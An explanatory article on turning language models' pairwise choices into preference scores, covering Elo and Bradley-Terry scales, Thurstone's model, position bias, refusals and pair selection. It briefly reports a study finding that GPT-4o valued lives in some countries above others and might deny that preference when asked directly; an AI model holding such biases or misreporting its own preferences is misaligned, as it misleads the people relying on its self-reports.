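# Deriving preference scores from pairwise judgements made by language models

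## What a preference score is and what it is used for

A preference score is a number assigned to an item, such as a task, an essay or a possible event, so that the difference between two items' scores predicts which item a language model will pick. Researchers show the model two items at a time, record its pick, repeat this over many pairs and compute the scores from these choices, rather than asking the model for the scores directly. Papers also call the score a utility, a rating or a strength.

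*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. The researchers, who work at the AI company Anthropic, wrote a list of 64 activities, some pleasant, some dull and some harmful. They asked Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the activities in pairs, in the form "Would you prefer to (A) … or (B) …?", and checked whether it favoured A or B as its next word. They compared every two activities twice, once in each order, which gave 64 × 63 = 4,032 comparisons in total and 126 for each activity.

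A single comparison, such as the model picking spreadsheet work over fraud, doesn't show how strongly the model prefers one activity to the other. With 126 results per activity, those that beat nearly everything end up at the top, those that lose to nearly everything end up at the bottom, and the rest fall in between. Sofroniew and colleagues summarised the results as Elo scores, the type of rating used for chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, "format data into tables and spreadsheets" scored 1374, and "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings" scored 583.

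In a complete round robin like this one, counting wins would give much the same order as a statistical model. The model also estimates how far apart the items are. When some pairs are missing, it accounts for the strength of each item's opponents, since three wins against strong items should raise a score more than three wins against weak ones.

### The model's own choices, and the model as judge

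Researchers use this procedure for two quite different purposes, and the mathematics looks identical in both.

Some researchers use preference scores to study the model itself. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world ("You receive a pet parrot", "AIs gain the legal right to own property") and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, offered a model two tasks from a pool of 6,000, ranging from maths problems to harmful requests, and let it choose which to complete. The items can also be abstract. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a protocol that compares 16 values by having a model work through 3,000 dilemmas. Each action the model chooses counts as a win for the values behind it and a loss for the values behind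 the rejected action.

In other work the model is a judge, and the scores describe the items it judges. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) asked models which of two conference submissions was better. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) applies the idea to the difficulty of exam questions. If the items are answers written by chatbots, researchers can credit each win to the chatbot instead of the answer, which produces a ranking of the chatbots.

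The two purposes differ in how a score can be shown to be wrong. A judge's scores can be checked against outside evidence, such as human reviewers' scores for the conference papers or real candidates' results on the exam questions. No comparable evidence exists for a model's choice between a pet parrot and a change in property law, so those scores have to be tested by whether the model's choices are consistent with one another and whether the scores predict anything else the model does.

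What a preference score measures depends on how the question is worded. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses forced choices about US city populations, atomic half-lives, jokes and the people in moral dilemmas. Scores from the city questions reflect what a model believes about population, not where it would "like" to be. In the moral dilemmas, the model selects the person to sacrifice and that person counts as the winner, so a high score means that the model sacrifices the person more often.

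### Why pairs, and what they cost

Instead of comparing items in pairs, a model can rate each one from 1 to 10. This takes one question per item, but models tend to use only a few of the numbers.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 rate chatbot answers from 0 to 100, and the model used only about 20 distinct values. Landesberg then took 7,000 pairs of answers to the same prompt and compared choosing the answer with the higher rating against showing GPT-5 both answers and asking which was better. The ratings tied on 59.8% of the pairs and the direct comparisons on 3.9%, although the prompt allowed ties. Choosing by rating achieved 21.1% of the possible improvement in average quality over picking at random, and choosing by direct comparison achieved 61.2%. (About 500 of the pairs set a normal answer against a deliberately unhelpful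 one, which inflates both figures.) Where the ratings tied but the reference labels did not, the direct comparisons were right 78.5% of the time, so GPT-5 could often tell apart answers it had rated the same.

A stronger judge does not necessarily fix this. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), two models judged descriptions of how a simulated lander had fared. The stronger model was more accurate than the weaker one at comparing descriptions but less accurate at rating them, because its ratings clustered at 0 and 9.

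Ratings also vary between calls to the model, because each item is rated in a separate call and nothing ensures that a 7 means the same thing in each. Huang and Zhou ran the same rating prompt three times over 11,513 submissions to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, and found an intraclass correlation of 0.417, which means that about 42% of the variance in a single rating came from differences between papers. In a pairwise comparison, the model sees both items at once, so it doesn't have to apply the same scale across calls. *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026) gives much the same reason for preferring pairs.

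Preference scores can also describe a model's own preferences. Mazeika and colleagues inferred from many forced choices that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others, and noted that the model may deny having any such preference if asked directly.

The case for comparing pairs is weaker than it first looks, and the best evidence of this comes from Huang and Zhou. On a sample of 232 papers, 97% of GPT-4o-mini's ratings fell between 6 and 8, and 87 papers shared the highest rating. Yet the ratings ordered the papers about as well as Elo scores from comparisons did. The rank correlation with human reviewers' scores was 0.422 for ratings and 0.410 for Elo, a difference small enough to be noise. With a fixed cut-off of 6, Elo rejected 66.4% of the weak papers, against 4.3% for ratings. But that advantage came from where the scores fell on the scale, partly because Huang and Zhou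 had stretched the Elo scores to run from 1 to 10. When they moved each method's cut-off to match the true rejection rate on the full set of papers, ratings did slightly better, though neither method did well.

These results probably conflict less than they seem to. Landesberg compared answers to a single prompt, which are often close in quality, and ties cause the most trouble there. Huang and Zhou's sample ran from the worst submissions to the best, so a coarse rating could still get the broad order right. The judges also differed, and GPT-4o-mini is much weaker than GPT-5. Pairwise judgements seem most worthwhile when the items are close in quality or when the distances between them matter as well as their order.

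Pairwise judgements can be more easily swayed by distracting features than absolute scores. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took lower-quality answers and added distracting features that a judge model tends to favour. This flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of absolute scores.

Pairwise comparison also takes many more questions than rating. A set of n items makes n(n−1)/2 pairs, or n(n−1) questions if each pair runs in both orders, and a panel of judge models multiplies that by the number of judges. Sofroniew and colleagues asked all 4,032 questions for 64 activities. The 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* would need 249,500, compared with 500 for ratings, and a pool of 6,000 tasks would need almost 36 million. With large sets, researchers therefore ask about a selection of pairs and use the statistical model to place every item on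 a common scale. Huang and Zhou used 1,160 comparisons for their 232 papers, where 26,796 pairs were possible. Even a sparse design takes more model calls than rating. In their run on the full conference, Elo took 12.5 calls per paper and ratings took 3.

### The scale

Suppose items A and B have scores s(A) and s(B). The most common model turns the gap between them into a probability with the logistic curve, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1:

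p = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

Here p is the probability that the model picks A. The same relation reads more simply the other way round:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = s(A) − s(B)

If p is the probability of picking A, the odds of picking A are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of those odds. A gap of 1 on this scale means odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance of picking the option with the higher score.

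Elo points are the same thing in a different unit. Multiplying log-odds by 400/ln 10, about 173.7, gives a scale on which every 400 points multiply the odds by ten:

| Gap in Elo points | Gap in log-odds | Odds | Chance of picking the higher item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.58 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 1.15 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 2.30 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 4.61 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

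The chance of a win rises more and more slowly as the gap in scores grows. The first 100 points add 14 percentage points, while the step from 700 to 800 adds less than one. Large gaps are therefore hard to measure by comparing two activities directly. On the standard scale, the 1,091-point gap between being trusted with something important and formatting tables implies odds of more than 500 to 1. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between those two only twice, so the estimate of the gap has to come from comparisons involving all the activities in between.

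This works because log-odds add along a chain of comparisons, so the odds multiply. If a model picks A over B at odds of 3 to 1, and B over C at 4 to 1, the scale implies that it picks A over C at 12 to 1, or 92% of the time. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) retraces a 1955 argument that derives the logistic version, usually called the Bradley-Terry model, from this rule. The rule is an assumption, and real choices can violate it.

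Only differences between scores have meaning. Adding 1,000 to every activity's score leaves every gap, and so every predicted choice, exactly as it was. The zero point is a convention, and several familiar ways of reading numbers fail as a result:

- 2465 is not "about four times" 583.
- A score above zero, or above the average, does not show that the model favours the item in any absolute sense. If all 64 activities were unpleasant, one of them would still come top.
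- Scores from two separate experiments do not share a scale unless something links them, such as a set of items that appears in both.

The gap between two scores also measures how consistently the model picks one item over the other. A model that prefers tea to coffee only slightly, but picks tea every time, would show an enormous gap.

### Where the method comes from

The method began in psychology with Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), which linked the distance between two sensations to how often an observer tells them apart. Thurstone argued that the same law applies to the quality of specimens in an educational scale and to opinions on public issues. He soon gave it what he called a "rather severe test" in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, which noted that the law ideally needs one observer to judge every pair several hundred times. Few people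 would do this, but it is practical with a language model. Thurstone used the normal curve and the Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic curve, but the fitted results usually differ very little. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked out the logistic version for chess tournaments in 1929 (Hamilton and colleagues give 1928), and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952. Arpad Elo's closely related system has supplied official chess rankings since the 1960s, according to *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017). Developers of language models later used the Bradley-Terry model to learn from people's choices between two answers, and papers such as *Utility Engineering* then applied the method of paired choices to the models themselves.

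### Four terms for the inside of a model

Researchers can read and change the numbers inside a language model that lead to its choice, which Thurstone could not do with his observers. This work often uses four terms.

- Token logits are the raw numbers that a model computes for each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. If only A and B count as answers, the logit of A minus the logit of B is the log-odds of answering A.
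- Activations are the vectors of numbers that a model computes at each token and each layer while it processes text. Every layer works on the activations from the layer before, and the last layer's activations determine the token logits.
- A probe is a simple function, usually a weighted sum, that reads a quantity off the activations. Gilg and colleagues, for example, trained one to predict a task's preference score from the activations at the end of the task's text.
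- Steering means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs, to see how its output changes. A successful probe shows only that the activations carry information about the choice, whereas steering tests whether changing them changes what the model picks.

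## Collecting the pairwise judgements

Before fitting scores, a researcher has to decide how to word the question, what to record as the answer, which item to show first, which pairs to ask about and what to do when the model gives no usable reply. These decisions affect the scores, and a better statistical model can't always correct for a bad decision.

### The question

In the simplest format, researchers ask the model which of two items it prefers and tell it to respond with only "A" or "B", as Mazeika and colleagues did with their states of the world. This works for almost any item, including ones the model could never bring about, such as a 10% fall in global poverty. But the answer has no consequences. It is a stated preference, whereas researchers infer a revealed preference from what someone actually chooses.

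Gilg and colleagues came closer to measuring revealed preferences, because their model completed the task it chose. This method limits the items to tasks that the model can complete in a reply, and the replies take longer to generate. Researchers also have to work out from each reply which task the model took on, and in the steering experiments they used another model to do this.

Researchers can also infer a model's choice from its reply, without asking it to choose. *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* (Hua, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used 43,960 user requests that each set two values against each other. In one, a volunteer on a police cold case asked how to recover deleted files, which set "legal justice" against "experience sharing". Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to give technical guidance. The grader scored this reply 2 out of 6 for legal justice and 0 for experience sharing, so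 legal justice won. The format resembles ordinary use, but the result depends on the grader and on what a label like "legal justice" covers. Some requests were phrased to favour one value, so Hua and colleagues added a term to the Bradley-Terry model to allow for this.

It isn't clear how much the wording matters. Mazeika and colleagues rephrased their question, translated it, changed its punctuation, replaced A and B with labels such as Red and Blue, and placed it after long software-engineering logs. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, scores from the different versions correlated strongly. However, these changes kept the meaning the same, and when outcomes range from a free kayak to an asteroid impact, a strong correlation mostly shows that the broad order stayed the same. Gilg and colleagues cite a warning by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) that the format substantially shapes what researchers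 measure. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes how, in maths problems that compare two quantities, words such as "more" and "less" in the question pulled models towards answering with the same word, even when the questions were logically equivalent. It is therefore worth trying a few hundred pairs in two or three wordings before the main run.

### Ties and reasoning

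Most of these studies force a choice between A and B. Allowing ties lets the language model mark two items as close, but the researcher must then either count each tie as half a win for both items or fit a statistical model that treats ties as a separate outcome. Ties may also be rare, as in Landesberg's comparisons.

*UPA* (2026) describes a finer scale, on which 5 means a strong preference for the first response, 3 a tie and 1 a strong preference for the second. The judge model rates each pair in both orders, and the two ratings are combined into a number between 0 and 1. For example, an item that gets a 4 when shown first and a 3 when shown second could earn 3 and 2 points out of 4, for a score of (3 + 2)/8 = 0.625. This score records more than a win or a loss, but it is not a probability, because a model that reports a "slight preference" for an item won't necessarily pick it 62.5% of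 the time.

Researchers can also let the model reason before it answers. This takes more tokens, and the token logits no longer measure how close the decision was. Once the model has written "so I would pick the first task", its probability of answering A is nearly 1, even if the decision was close. Researchers have to run the reasoning several times and count the answers to find out how close it was.

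### What to record

A hard outcome records only which item won. Sofroniew and colleagues used hard outcomes, although they also had the token logits. They started the model's answer with an opening bracket, compared the logits for A and B, and recorded only which was larger, so a 51% preference and a 99% preference each counted as one win.

Repeated sampling recovers some of the lost detail. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) asked GPT-5.1 about each pair of teaching scenarios ten times, five in each order, and used each scenario's share of wins as the probability of choosing it. Mazeika and colleagues also ran each prompt ten times. Both used a temperature of 1, at which samples follow the model's own probabilities. At temperature 0, the model gives its most likely answer every time, so repeating the prompt adds almost no information.

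Ten samples can only give probabilities in steps of 0.1, and these are noisy. A model with no preference at all will split 7 to 3, or more unevenly, about a third of the time. The largest finite log-odds that ten samples can show is 2.2, from a 9 to 1 split, which equals about 380 Elo points. Beyond that, most pairs look the same:

| True chance of picking the item | Log-odds | Chance that it wins all ten samples |
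|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.2 | 0.3% |
| 90% | 2.2 | 35% |
| 99% | 4.6 | 90% |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 99% |

Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of samples affected GPT-4o's scores more than the temperature did.

Using token logits avoids sampling noise. If the logit is 21.3 for A and 20.8 for B, the log-odds of A are 0.5 and its probability is 62%, from a single call. This soft outcome distinguishes 99% from 99.9%. But the researcher needs access to the logits, which some commercial services don't provide, and the answer has to be a single token. The calculation also ignores every token other than A and B. If those two together have only 5% of the total probability, the model was probably about to write something else, such as a refusal, so their combined probability is worth recording too.

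Even a precise probability applies only to the wording and option order used to obtain it. How researchers record the judgements also affects the spread of the fitted scores, which matters when they compare effect sizes.

### Position bias

Position bias is a model's tendency to pick the option in a particular position, regardless of its content. The usual remedy is to show the model each pair in both orders, though it is less obvious how to combine the two answers.

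The direction of the bias depends on the model. Mazeika and colleagues found that, on pairs where neither item was a clear favourite, GPT-4o leaned towards A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned strongly towards B. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that when models picked a score from a written list, some favoured the first option and others the last. A correction estimated for one model therefore may not suit another.

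Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, made some of the most recent measurements. They took four-option exam questions, moved the correct answer to A, B, C or D throughout the test, and compared accuracy across the four positions. The table gives the gap between the best and worst positions in percentage points, for models not running in a special "thinking" mode:

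| Model | Direct answer, English | "Think step by step", English | "Think step by step", Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models and step-by-step reasoning reduce position bias, and that thinking models, which reason at length before answering, are almost immune. The benefit of reasoning is fairly clear for most models, but the effect of size is less regular. On direct answers, DeepSeek-V4 had a larger gap than DeepSeek-V3.2, and Qwen3-235B had a larger gap than the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 (6.6). A strong model, such as GPT-5.2, can also be stable in one language and not in another. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised the gap for direct answers from 15.3 to 56.9 points in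 Qwen3-1.7B and from 1.6 to 10.1 in DeepSeek-V3.2. Li and colleagues suspect that the correct letters in such examples may be unevenly distributed, so anyone who puts examples in a preference prompt should balance the answer letters.

These questions had correct answers, which reasoning can find whatever the order of the options. Position bias may affect preferences between similar items more, since the review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* reports that the bias is most pronounced when the options are close in quality. It also describes two measures that researchers can calculate on their own pairs. Position consistency is how stable a judgement is when the options swap places, and preference fairness is how strongly the model favours one place. Researchers need both, because sampled answers to close pairs will often change by chance, even without any bias.

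The two orders can disagree when the model favours whichever item comes first. Suppose the true log-odds of picking item X over item Y are 0.5, a 62% chance, and that coming first adds 2 to an item's log-odds of being picked. The log-odds of picking X are then 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 when X is first and 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 when Y is first.

| | Log-odds of picking X | Probability of picking X | Hard outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
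| X shown first | 2.5 | 0.924 | X wins |
| X shown second | −1.5 | 0.182 | X loses |
| Average of the probabilities | 0.21 | 0.553 | |
| Average of the log-odds | 0.5 | 0.622 | |

Averaging the probabilities removes more than half of the preference. Averaging the log-odds recovers it exactly, because X gains 2 in one order and loses 2 in the other. With hard outcomes, X wins once and loses once, which looks like indifference. The same would happen for any true log-odds between −2 and 2, so even a preference of 7 to 1 would disappear from the record of that pair. Comparisons with other items can recover some of it, since a slightly stronger item will beat a few more of its opponents in both orders.

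Averaging the probabilities shrinks the preferences, and *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the averaged probabilities also generally don't fit any single set of Bradley-Terry scores. For example, if three items are spaced 2 apart on the log-odds scale and every comparison has a position bias of 2, averaging reduces each gap of 2 to 1.05. The first and third items should then appear 2.10 apart, but their own averaged probability gives 2.74. A researcher could easily mistake this mismatch for inconsistent preferences. The error is small if the bias is small. With a bias of 0.5, averaging turns true log-odds of 0.5 into 0.47.

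Averaging the log-odds works with token logits but often fails with counts, because a 10 to 0 result has infinite log-odds. Cai and colleagues instead put position into the model itself:

log-odds of picking X = s(X) − s(Y) + b if X is first, or s(X) − s(Y) − b if X is second

The researcher estimates one value of b for each judge model, along with the scores. It is positive if the judge favours the option shown first and negative if it favours the one shown second. The formula assumes that the bias is equally strong for every pair, which researchers can check if they have logits for both orders.

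Mazeika and colleagues instead interpret "always pick A" as the way a model expresses indifference in a forced choice, and argue that a split result should count as 50–50. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered A whichever option was listed first. At $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car. As further support, they show that scores fitted to both orders predict held-out choices much better than scores that ignore order.

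The evidence doesn't show whether the model is indifferent when its choice changes with the order of the options, because a constant bias towards A would produce the same pattern. Such a bias would decide close comparisons without visibly affecting lopsided ones, and combining the two orders would improve the fit in either case. The distinction affects the scores, because a model with a constant bias may still have a real preference in the pairs where its choice changes. Token logits could help distinguish the two explanations. If the model is indifferent, the log-odds of picking a given option should be about as far above zero in one order as they are below it in the other. Values like 2.5 and −1.5 would suggest a preference for that option.

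When they measured their scores, Gilg and colleagues showed each pair in one randomly chosen order to avoid asking every question twice. Position then favours no item on average, but it still biases each result, which adds noise for items with few comparisons. Cai and colleagues prove that b can be separated from the scores even if every pair appears in only one order, provided that the comparisons link all the items and at least one loop of comparisons has orders that don't cancel out.

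Suppose a researcher compares new items only with a fixed set of reference items and always shows the new item first. If the new items do well, they may be better, or the model may favour the first position. The researcher cannot distinguish these explanations by collecting more data in the same way, but can do so by reversing the order for some of the pairs.

### Which pairs to compare

With a few dozen items, a researcher can ask the model about every pair, as Sofroniew and colleagues did. Autenrieth asked about all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios ten times each, which took 102,960 calls. For 3,600 items, the same design would need about 6.5 million pairs and 65 million calls, so the researcher has to choose which pairs to ask about.

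The comparisons have to link all the items, directly or through other items. In graph theory terms, the graph with items as points and comparisons as lines has to be connected. If the model compares recipes only with recipes and poems only with poems, the data can't show how far the recipes' scores are from the poems' scores. A single chain of comparisons would connect all the items, but it is a poor design because every error along the chain adds to the uncertainty about the distance between the scores at its ends.

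Choosing pairs at random is simple, but it spreads the comparisons unevenly. With 3,600 items and 9,000 random pairs, each item has five comparisons on average, yet about 24 items would probably have none. A random regular graph avoids this by giving every item the same number of randomly chosen opponents. Such a graph is almost certain to be connected if the set is large and each item has at least three opponents. Giving each of the 3,600 items five opponents also takes 9,000 pairs, or 0.14% of all possible pairs.

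In data collected for other purposes, contests may be spread much less evenly across items. Hua and colleagues averaged about 27 contests per value across 3,302 values, but when they listed the top "bad" values for several models, they kept only values with more than about 30 contests.

Adaptive designs use the results so far to choose the next pairs, favouring close contests because they provide more information. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information from one comparison is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first item wins. This is 0.25 for an even contest and about 0.01 when one item wins 99% of the time, so the even contest provides about 25 times as much information.

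The procedure used by Mazeika and colleagues works as follows:

1. Draw a random regular graph, ask the model about those pairs and fit a first set of scores.
2. For every pair not yet asked about, calculate the gap between the two current scores and the number of comparisons the two items have had in total.
3. Keep the pairs that are among the lowest on both measures, and draw the next batch from them at random. If there are too few, relax the cut-offs, and then fill the batch with random pairs.
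4. Ask about the new pairs, fit the scores again and repeat from step 2.

Mazeika and colleagues report that this gave higher accuracy than random sampling for the same number of questions. An optional last step adds "pseudolabels", which are the fitted model's confident predictions for pairs the language model was not asked about, and refits the scores. Pseudolabels contain no new evidence about the language model, so researchers should not count them as data when judging how well the scores fit.

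Adaptive selection also has drawbacks. It concentrates the questions on close pairs, where position bias changes the most answers, so balancing the presentation order matters more. It can make the scores look more reliable than they are. Setting aside a random sample of pairs from the start, and using them only for checking, is a sensible precaution.

Even in a large pool, an item's score depends somewhat on which other items are there, as well as on which pairs are compared. Gilg and colleagues tested the effect of the other items by removing each of their five sources of tasks in turn, along with every comparison that involved it, and refitting the remaining scores. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.931 to 0.990. Removing Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, had the largest effect, and removing a benchmark of mostly harmful requests had the smallest.

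### Refusals and invalid answers

Models sometimes refuse both options, answer "it depends" or begin a task without making clear which one. Researchers often leave these replies out. Gilg and colleagues, for instance, reported the chance of choosing a task given that the model responded. Leaving replies out is harmless when they are rare and scattered across items, as in one of their experiments, where they excluded the 0.7% of cases they could not parse. But refusals depend on the items, so they are rarely scattered in this way.

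Suppose a model compares a harmless task with a harmful one 100 times. It picks the harmless task 60 times and the harmful task twice, and it refuses 38 times. There are at least three ways to record this:

| Treatment of refusals | Share won by the harmless task | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 97% | 3.4 |
| Count them against the harmful task | 98% | 3.9 |
| Count them as ties | 79% | 1.3 |

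Treating the refusals as ties would make the harmful task look much more acceptable than it is. Counting them against the harmful task makes sense if that task caused the refusals, which a researcher can check by reading the replies.

When both tasks in a pair are harmful, the model may refuse 95 times out of 100, and leaving out the refusals then bases the result on five answers. Across a whole set, the harmful items get their scores mostly from losing to harmless ones. This puts them at the bottom but gives little information about their order or how far down they should be. If they never win, they have no finite best-fitting scores. If every comparison between a group of items and the rest is left out, the comparison graph is no longer connected.

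Comparing the logits of A and B always produces a winner, even when the model would refuse to take part in either activity. The result shows which of the two the model favours, but not whether it would do either. A researcher who needs to know this can add "do neither" as an item and compare it with the others.

Refusals may also follow different rules from other choices. Hua and colleagues rewrote borderline requests to appeal to values that a model had ranked highly, but across all models this did not lower the refusal rate. They suggest that models learn something like hard rules in training, which override their other values. If so, counting every refusal as an ordinary loss mixes the effects of these rules with the model's preferences in one score.

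The safest practice is to save the full reply to every question, along with the order of the options, and to record refusals, ties and unreadable answers as separate categories. The researcher can then report the refusal rate for each item and fit the scores more than once, treating these answers differently each time. Any score that changes a lot between fits needs a warning next to it.

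## Fitting scores with the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models

Suppose a language model compares three items, A, B and C, ten times per pair. A beats B 8 times, B beats C 7 times and A beats C 9 times, so A has 17 wins, B 9 and C 4. The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models can each turn these 30 results into three scores. They make different assumptions about the role of chance in each choice, but give almost the same answer on data like these. Items that never lose are a much bigger problem than choosing between the two models.

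### The Bradley-Terry likelihood

The Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic choice rule, in which the log-odds of picking one item over another equal the gap between their scores. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, writes the rule with strengths instead of scores. An item's strength is π = e^s, where s is its score, and the rule becomes

p(i beats j) = π(i) / (π(i) + π(j))

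For the three items, the first two results nearly determine the scores. Eight wins out of ten means odds of 4 to 1, or log-odds of 1.39, and seven out of ten means log-odds of 0.85. If these were the true gaps, A would score 2.23 above C and would beat it 90% of the time, which matches the observed 9 wins out of 10.

Real results rarely agree this well, so the researcher needs a rule for reconciling them. The usual rule is maximum likelihood, which picks the scores that make the observed results most probable. If w(i,j) is the number of times i beat j, and the comparisons are independent, the logarithm of that probability is

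L = Σ w(i,j) ln p(i beats j)

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs. The slope of L with respect to the score of item i is

(wins of i) − Σ n(i,j) p(i beats j)

where n(i,j) is the number of times the language model compared i with j. At the maximum every slope is zero, so each item's actual wins equal the wins that its score predicts. For A, this means that 10 × p(A beats B) + 10 × p(A beats C) must come to 17.

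These equations fix only the gaps between scores, so the researcher has to choose a zero point. *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) makes the strengths add up to 1. Newman makes the scores average zero, so an item's strength is its odds of beating an item with an average score. A third option is to set one item's score to zero.

### Finding the scores step by step

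Setting the slope to zero and rearranging gives

π(i) = (wins of i) / Σ [n(i,j) / (π(i) + π(j))]

The strength of item i appears on both sides, so in general no formula gives the answer directly. Zermelo's method from 1929 is to start with a guess and improve it repeatedly:

1. Give every item a strength of 1.
2. For each item, take each opponent in turn, divide the number of comparisons between them by the sum of their current strengths, and add up the results.
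3. Divide the item's wins by this total to get its new strength.
4. Rescale the strengths so that the scores average zero.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the strengths stop changing, then take logarithms to get the scores.

In the first round of the example, every total in step 2 is 10/2 + 10/2 = 10, so the new strengths are 1.7, 0.9 and 0.4 before rescaling. The later rounds go as follows:

| Round | Strength of A | Strength of B | Strength of C | Gap A–B | Gap B–C |
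|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 2.78 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 1.10 | 0.87 |
| Final | 3.31 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 1.38 | 0.84 |

The final scores are 1.20 for A, −0.18 for B and −1.02 for C. Hunter shows that each round increases the likelihood and that the procedure reaches the same scores from any starting point, provided finite best-fitting scores exist.

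Zermelo's method can be slow. It needs about 11 rounds to bring both gaps within 0.01 of their final values, even with three items. Newman rearranged the same equation into a different update:

new π(i) = Σ [w(i,j) π(j) / (π(i) + π(j))] / Σ [w(j,i) / (π(i) + π(j))]

This update reaches the same scores. If the researcher updates one item at a time and uses each new value immediately, three rounds are enough for the example. In Newman's simulations with 1,000 items and 50,000 comparisons, Zermelo's method took 1,270 rounds on average and Newman's took 12. The gain was smaller on real data. With 9,097 photographs and 247,531 human judgements of which of two photographed people was older, the number of rounds fell from 911 to 22. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) studies a family of such updates and describes Newman's as typically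 the fastest.

*Bradley-Terry Models in R* explains that standard software for generalised linear models can fit the scores, in practice by logistic regression. Each comparison is a row and each item is a column. The row has 1 for the item shown first, −1 for the item shown second and 0 for all the others, and the outcome is whether the first item won. Dropping one item's column sets its score to zero. Hunter notes that if the regression includes a constant term, the constant estimates what sports statisticians call home advantage. When a language model is the judge, this constant is the position bias b in Cai and colleagues' model.

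Soft outcomes fit into the same equations. A probability of 0.62 counts as 0.62 of a win for one item and 0.38 of a win for the other. However, the software treats these fractions as if they came from separate random choices, so its standard errors will be wrong.

### Thurstone's model with equal variances

Thurstone assumed that the impression an item makes on an observer varies from one occasion to the next, and that the observer picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at the time. He was describing people, but the resulting formula can describe a language model's choices whether or not the model has anything like impressions.

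Suppose item i's impressions follow a normal distribution with mean μ(i) and variance σ², and the impressions of different items are independent. The difference between the impressions of i and j is then also normal, with mean μ(i) − μ(j) and variance 2σ². Item i wins when this difference is above zero, so

p(i beats j) = Φ((μ(i) − μ(j)) / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. The data can't determine σ, because doubling σ and all the means would leave every probability unchanged. The researcher therefore chooses a unit, and the simplest choice is σ√2 = 1. The means are the preference scores, and the gap between two of them is the inverse of Φ applied to the choice probability.

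In the example, 80% corresponds to a gap of 0.84 and 70% to a gap of 0.52. Together they put A 1.37 above C, which implies that A wins 91% of the time, compared with 90% in the Bradley-Terry model. Fitting all three results at once by maximum likelihood gives:

| Comparison | Observed | Bradley-Terry | Thurstone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.800 | 0.798 | 0.793 |
| B over C | 0.700 | 0.698 | 0.692 |
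| A over C | 0.900 | 0.902 | 0.906 |

The fitted gaps are 0.82 and 0.50 in the Thurstone model and 1.38 and 0.84 in the Bradley-Terry model. The two models use different units, and dividing a Bradley-Terry gap by 1.7 gives roughly the Thurstone gap. Anyone comparing scores from two papers should check whether each used Thurstone or Bradley-Terry.

A researcher could hardly tell from data of this kind which model is right. Even if they knew the first two probabilities exactly, they would need about 3,000 comparisons between A and C to distinguish 90% from 91% with reasonable confidence.

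The models differ more in the tails, where one item nearly always wins. Suppose that each item in a chain beats the next one 90% of the time. The table shows the odds that each model predicts for the first item against a later one:

| Steps along the chain | Bradley-Terry | Thurstone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 2 | 81 to 1 | about 190 to 1 |
| 3 | 729 to 1 | about 16,500 to 1 |

The logistic curve has heavier tails than the normal curve, so it allows for more upsets. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, write that statisticians usually prefer the logistic curve because its heavier tails fit real comparisons better and because it is easier to compute. The choice of curve also affects the spacing of the scores. The score gap for a 99.9% preference is 5.0 times the gap for an 80% preference in a Bradley-Terry fit, but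 only 3.7 times in a Thurstone fit. The two models will usually put the items in the same order, but the most extreme items will be further from the middle in a Bradley-Terry fit.

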